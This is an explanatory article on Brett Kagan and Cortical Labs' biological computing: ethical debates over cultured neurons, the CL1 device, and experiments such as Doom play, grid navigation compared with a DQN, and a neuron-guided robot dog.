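Researchers disagree about what to do if no test is reliable. Sawai and colleagues favoured the precautionary principle, which means limiting research when it might cause serious harm, even without proof. Kagan and his co-authors answered that restrictions can also do harm, by delaying treatments and prolonging experiments on animals far more complex than anything in a dish. They preferred guidelines on best practice. In the 2023 review, Kagan and colleagues argued for "anticipatory governance", in which researchers, the public and other interested groups discuss likely problems as a technology develops and adjust the rules as they learn more.

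They also argued that scientists will probably find reliable signs of morally important states only by developing the technology further. *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* (Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. Researchers would derive a prediction from a theory of, for example, consciousness, test it on neurons in a controlled environment, and use the result to improve the theory. This is an advantage over studying whole brains, where individual factors are hard to isolate. However, researchers could create a system capable of suffering before they know how to recognise one. The approach therefore needs a rule for when to stop, but the 2023 review leaves the ethical limits for the public and other interested groups to work out. Kagan, as a shareholder in Cortical Labs, has a financial interest in where those limits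 are set.

In a 2022 article on legal rights, the legal scholar Joshua Jowitt argued from the Pong result that responsiveness may already imply a capacity to suffer. The design of the experiment gives his argument some support. The cultures changed their activity in a way that made random pulses less frequent, and people often assume that an animal that learns to avoid something finds it unpleasant.

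Kagan's 2023 review suggests that moral status may depend on the ability to have a range of good and bad experiences, which a highly intelligent system could lack. Because simple learning rules can produce avoidance, avoidance alone would not be enough evidence of this ability. This is a good, if indirect, reply to the claim that responsiveness proves suffering, but it does not rule suffering out. The review cites a later article by Jowitt on legal status and notes only that the question needs further consideration.

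The 2022 commentary is less careful. It describes organoids as a research model "that does not experience suffering", although it has just argued that nobody has an adequate test for consciousness in such tissue. Its comparison with simple animals suggests that suffering is unlikely but does not rule it out.

Others accept that current systems probably feel nothing but want protections sooner. *Playing Brains* (2023) takes this view of DishBrain and its possible successors. Birch sees early warning signs that organoid research could soon create some form of sentience, and recommends erring on the side of caution. They disagree with Kagan mostly about whether rules should wait for evidence of consciousness or be ready before it appears.

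### Donors and laboratory animals

In 2020 Kagan said that stem cells made from skin avoid the ethical issues. He and his colleagues were more cautious in the 2023 review. They wrote that donors should learn what researchers may build from their cells, have time to weigh the risks and benefits, and be able to negotiate fair terms. They expected informed consent to be "particularly challenging" because the finished systems might do complex things. But they did not think that consent should delay early research, because giving skin, saliva or a little blood carries minimal risk and a few donors can supply cells for many systems.

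When one person's cells end up in many devices, some of them commercial, the original consent has to cover a wide range of uses. Relying on a few donors also conflicts with the review's recommendation to use lines from a wider range of donors. Most existing stem-cell lines come from people of European ancestry, and drugs can work differently in people with other genetic backgrounds. The review also describes stem-cell lines as coming from consenting donations of adult tissue, but both human lines in the DishBrain experiment came from the foreskins of newborn boys, who could not consent for themselves.

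Kagan does not think that human cells deserve special protection just because they are human. The 2022 commentary supports this by calling the difference between how human and mouse neurons played Pong "minimal and quantitative only". Later that year, the *Neuron* paper presented the same kind of difference as the first functional evidence that human neurons process information better. Both descriptions can be true, but the commentary played down the difference while the *Neuron* paper emphasized it, in line with their different arguments.

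The strongest practical case for the technology is as an alternative to animal experiments. Drug developers often test treatments for brain disease on rodents, which is slow and expensive. Zebrafish allow faster tests but resemble humans less. Ordinary cell cultures can show whether a drug changes the cells' chemistry or firing, but not whether it changes how they process information. A culture that performs a task could show that too, and researchers could grow it from a patient's own cells.

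The review supports this use with the subsidiarity principle, under which researchers should run a test on whatever has the lowest moral status and can still provide the answer. Choosing between a rat and a flat layer of neurons is easy, but the choice would become harder with more elaborate cultures, because applying the principle requires ranking their moral status against an animal's. The more immediate limit is scientific, since researchers would first have to show that results from a dish predict what happens in patients. In the *Neuron* reply, Kagan and his co-authors said they had never implied that such systems could replace animal research completely.

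### Living neurons and silicon

In the 2022 paper, Kagan and colleagues suggested that computers containing living neurons might outperform purely silicon hardware. They also suggested that a general form of synthetic biological intelligence could, in theory, arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are efficient and have been shaped by evolution. That looks much less likely now, since silicon systems have become far more general while cultured neurons still perform narrow tasks.

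The 2023 review focuses on tasks that might suit neurons, such as controlling robots that must learn quickly from little data and adapt as conditions change. It also argues that moving even a small share of computing to living cells could help the environment by saving energy. As evidence, it compares the brain's low power use with the 9.9 million watts used by Fujitsu's K supercomputer. Like the earlier comparison with AlphaGo, this leaves out the power used by the equipment that keeps cultured cells alive. A DishBrain culture is also far smaller than a brain and cannot do the supercomputer's work, so a useful comparison would measure the energy a culture and a computer use for the same task.

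## The CL1 computer, recent experiments and Kagan's present role

The CL1 is a biological computer that Cortical Labs announced in March 2025. It puts the main parts of the DishBrain laboratory into one box: human neurons on a multielectrode array, equipment that keeps them alive, and a computer that runs the user's code. Researchers can buy a unit or rent time on the company's units over the internet.

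### Cells, electrodes and life support

Cortical Labs makes the neurons from induced pluripotent stem cells, and Chong was one of the volunteers who donated cells. Accounts differ on how many neurons a unit holds. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports about 800,000, on an array with 64 electrodes, 60 of them available to users. But in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) report at most 200,000 on each chip. The number probably depends on how a laboratory prepares the culture. The array is far coarser than DishBrain's, which had 26,400 electrodes, so users can directly stimulate and record only a small sample of the cells.

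The cells need warmth, a controlled supply of gas and regular changes of the liquid that feeds them. The CL1 has a pump that can change the liquid automatically, but in the Honda study the team used it for only nine of the 26 cultures. For the other 17, the team used the CL1 as a small incubator and changed the liquid by hand every day. The neurons were about 90 days old when the experiments began.

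### How a user's code reaches the neurons

Users control the cells with programs written in the programming language Python, which send commands to the CL1 through an application programming interface (API). The commands specify which electrodes should pulse, how strongly, how often and for how long. The CL1 delivers the pulses, detects the spikes that follow and reports the electrode number and time of each one. The user's program interprets the spikes and chooses the next pulses, forming a closed loop. The company puts the loop's delay at under a millisecond, compared with about five for DishBrain.

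Cortical Cloud offers the same kind of access to units in Melbourne, so customers don't need a laboratory. Cortical Labs also provides a simulator that produces random spikes or replays recorded ones, so people can test code without living cells. *CP$^2$N$^2$* (2026), a project on managing unconventional computing hardware, used only the simulator.

Cortical Labs calls the CL1 the first "code deployable" biological computer, a claim that depends on a narrow definition. According to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, an earlier commercial system called NeuroRighter could connect cultured neurons in a closed loop. Another company, FinalSpark, had also described a remotely accessible platform in 2024 that used small balls of neural tissue. Cortical Labs added the combination of cells, life support and software in a single product.

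Kagan alone wrote *The CL1 as a platform technology to leverage biological neural system functions*, a 2025 article in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*. He and twelve co-authors wrote *Starting a synthetic biological intelligence lab from scratch*, published in *Patterns* the same year. In January 2026 Cortical Labs listed other people in its senior engineering posts, with David Hogan as chief technology officer and Andrew Doherty as chief hardware officer.

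### Price, lifetime, power and ethical approval

The CL1 cost $35,000 at its launch in March 2025, and the first units shipped mid-year. By November 2025 a week of cloud access cost $300. At that rate, it would take more than two years of renting to spend the price of a unit, though a buyer would also have to pay for fresh cells and laboratory work.

The company advertised that the cells would live for up to six months. Kagan said in April 2025 that it had kept some alive for as long as a year. When a culture dies, whatever it has learned is lost, because nobody can copy the connections between its neurons into a new culture.

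Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. This includes the hardware that supports the cells, which the earlier comparisons with a human brain left out, but not the energy used to grow the culture for roughly three months. The team compared the figure with the 579 to 641 watts that a workstation with a graphics processor may use, but cautioned that nobody yet knows how to measure the computing capacity of cultured neurons. Without such a measure, a lower wattage does not show that the CL1 is more efficient.

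Buyers must meet ethical standards, including getting approval to generate cell lines. This addresses ethical questions about donors more directly than the question of whether a culture could become conscious. Cloud customers do not grow any cells, so Cortical Labs is mainly responsible for obtaining proper consent from donors.

### Doom

In early 2026 the independent developer Sean Cole used the API to connect about 200,000 neurons to *Freedoom*, a free game that runs on the engine of the 1990s shooter *Doom*. Cole, who had never worked with neurons, took about a week. In *Living computers*, Chong's interviewer recalled that the story went viral and Elon Musk picked it up.

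The demonstration is good evidence that people outside neuroscience can use the interface. *Doom* is a much more complex game than Pong, since a player has to move through a three-dimensional space, find enemies and shoot them. But as with Pong, the cells received only pulses, and software turned their spikes into moves.

That software makes it hard to tell what the cells learned. If a program that translates the spikes also adjusts itself during training, the score can rise while the neurons stay the same. Even a fixed program can make play look purposeful if its rules, rather than the neurons, determine most of the moves. To show that the neurons had learned, an experimenter would have to keep the translation fixed and run controls like those in the Pong study, because video of successful play can't rule out these other explanations.

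### Racks in Melbourne and Singapore

In March 2026, Cortical Labs unveiled a facility in Melbourne that it called its first biological data centre, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026). The facility had 120 CL1 units by October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). A second installation, with 20 units, opened in August at the National University of Singapore's medical school, in partnership with the data-centre company DayOne.

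Both are tiny by industry standards. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reported the company's estimate of about 25 watts per unit, or 500 watts for the 20 units in Singapore. A conventional server rack uses several kilowatts but does far more computing. Stan noted that the partners promoted the Singapore rack as a way to save energy but gave no energy figures in their announcement, and Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark to support the claim. The racks are more useful for running many biological experiments at once, which is how the Honda study used the cloud service.

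### Searching for a code the cells can use

DishBrain's designers had to choose how to represent the ball, and they tried only a few of the possible ways. Zhou and colleagues searched more systematically. They describe the whole system as a chain of three steps:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the information from the task, e encodes it as pulses, b is the culture's response, and d decodes that response into an action, y. The researchers kept e and d fixed during each trial, so any improvement in performance had to come from b, the living cells, or from chance.

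In the simulated task, an agent on a six-by-six grid had to find food by following its smell. At each step it could move forward, turn left or turn right. When it reached the food, a new piece appeared elsewhere.

The cells received one signal, the direction in which the smell was strongest. In the later experiments, every electrode in a central region of the chip pulsed at the same rate, which indicated this direction. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, for example, 4 meant the food was to the left, 22 that it was ahead, and 40 that it was to the right or behind. The software then counted spikes in three outer regions, one for each action, and chose the action whose region was most active relative to its earlier spontaneous activity.

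Feedback followed the DishBrain pattern, with regular bursts after a step that had a positive reward and random pulses after any other step. The reward was 2 for reaching food, and the penalty was 0.2 for hitting a wall. Otherwise, the reward depended on whether the smell had become stronger.

In the paper's formula, the strength of the smell depends only on the distance to the food, which turning on the spot does not change. A correct turn would therefore have brought random pulses, just as a mistake would. Only moving forward could bring the regular bursts, which may explain why the cultures learned more about moving forward than about turning.

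### Almost 1,300 combinations

The team varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of each pulse, and two settings that controlled the speed of the game. This produced 1,296 combinations. The researchers first tested them in runs of 30 steps on sixteen cultures containing a mixture of cells from two brain regions. They then tested 64 of the combinations on ten other cultures, which contained only cortical neurons, and finally selected 12. The experiments took more than 4,000 hours in total.

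The maximum pulse rate mattered most in the first stage, and moderate settings of 40 to 60 pulses a second worked best. All 12 final combinations used the strongest pulses available.

In the second stage, five cultures played 150 steps without a break. The other five played five episodes of 30 steps, with two minutes of rest between episodes. The researchers compared the best results with recordings of spontaneous activity from cultures that were not adapting to the game, and with a version of DQN, one of the algorithms in the earlier Pong comparison. The cultures scored 3.6 times as much as the recordings in the continuous test and 5.6 times as much in the test with rests. They beat the DQN by 18% and 25%, respectively.

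To check whether the cells had learned the right responses, the team measured how often the chosen action matched the signal. Random choice among the three actions would match 33% of the time. The table shows the results for the test with rests.

| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Best-scoring 10% | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
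| Best 1%, with actions reassigned to other regions | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Worst-scoring 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Chips without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The improvement among the best performers supports the claim that some cultures adapted to the task, but it appeared late. The top 1% did no better in the fourth episode than in the first, and almost all their gain came in the last 30 steps. A longer experiment would show whether the gain lasts.

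The result also calls for caution because the team chose the groups by picking the best scores from many attempts, which favours lucky runs as well as good settings. This could exaggerate the improvement if the final episode weighed heavily in the choice, and the gain was indeed smaller in the top 10%. Zhou and colleagues report that the chosen settings also worked in different cultures and sessions, which is reassuring, but the cleanest test would be to fix the 12 combinations in advance and report every run on new cultures.

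In one control, reassigning the actions removed the improvement on average, so the link between regions and actions mattered. When the researchers swapped only left and right, however, about two-thirds of the upward trend remained, as the cells had mostly learned when to go forward. The chips without cells scored far below random choice, perhaps because they often gave no usable action. They are therefore more useful for checking for electrical artefacts than for judging how well the cells performed.

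### What beating the DQN means

Zhou and colleagues tested the software thoroughly in one respect. They tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN, many more than they tried with the cells, and tuned it for the same short amount of practice. The DQN still needed at least four times as many episodes to match the score the cultures reached after five.

But the researchers let the program learn from each experience only once. DQNs usually store past experiences and reuse them, which is one of the main ways they learn more from limited practice. The restriction makes the conditions for the program and the cells more alike, but it is not a limit of ordinary software. The researchers also excluded simpler methods, saying these would not capture complex learning. With three possible signals and three actions, a program could learn the basic responses using a table of nine numbers, and it might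 well have beaten both the DQN and the cells.

When the DQN had up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum score. The cultures' performance had not levelled off after five episodes, so their limit is unknown.

Training was also slow. The best settings took two or four seconds to present each signal and twice as long to give feedback, so each step took 6 to 12 seconds and 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes. A network as small as this DQN, with eight units in its hidden layer, could run on a cheap chip using far less energy than a CL1 does in that time. The experiment gives some evidence that neurons can learn this task from little practice, but no evidence that they save power on it.

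The researchers say they do not know whether the method would work with richer, continuous input, such as a camera image. They also cannot rule out that effects of one trial carried over into the next, because the rest between trials was as short as the rest between episodes. They avoid calling the improvement "memory" for now.

Nield reported on 31 October 2026 that the study had not been peer-reviewed but "has been presented at the NeurIPS 2026 conference". NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, usually meets in December, so the claim that the study had already been presented was probably premature. The two statements are also hard to reconcile because papers accepted for the main NeurIPS programme go through peer review. The May 2026 paper does not mention a conference, and it is safest to treat it as a preprint.

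### The robot dog

The robot dog was a separate demonstration by Cortical Labs. McRae (2026) covered it alongside the Honda study in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, published on 20 October 2026. The word "brains" in the headline is misleading for the company's work, since its neurons grow on a chip and lack the structure of a brain.

According to Nield, neurons on a chip directed the robot dog towards a target on a simple map. Their activity set its movement, and they received electrical feedback on its progress. Conventional software and motors presumably handled the walking. The experiment moved the idea from simulation to a physical robot, but Nield gives no success rate, number of trials or comparison with ordinary software, so it is unclear how well the neurons steered.

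Kagan called the dog "a simple demonstration" that makes the opportunity tangible. He told Nield that robots have become very good at physical control but that "determining where and when to do actions remains a challenge with traditional methods". He suggested that living neurons could eventually help robots make decisions in unpredictable places.

This is a sensible division of labour, because choosing a direction can be done more slowly than keeping a robot balanced. It is still a demanding task for the present technology, which Nield described as not particularly fast or efficient. The grid study, which has the better evidence, involved only one signal with three values and no moving obstacles. A convincing test would put the neurons and a modern robot controller in the same unfamiliar surroundings, with the same amount of practice, and count how often each reached its goal.

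### Kagan's titles in 2026

A copy of the company's page stored on 28 January 2026 still listed Chong as founder and chief executive and Kagan as chief scientific officer. A photograph caption in Stan's article of 20 August also listed Chong as "Founder and CEO". In an article of 31 October, Nield called Kagan co-founder and chief executive. If both articles were up to date, Kagan took over between late August and the end of October, but neither gives a date or a reason for a change. Kagan may also have remained chief scientific officer.

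Kagan has also kept his honorary post at the University of Melbourne, which in June 2026 gave his rank as principal fellow.
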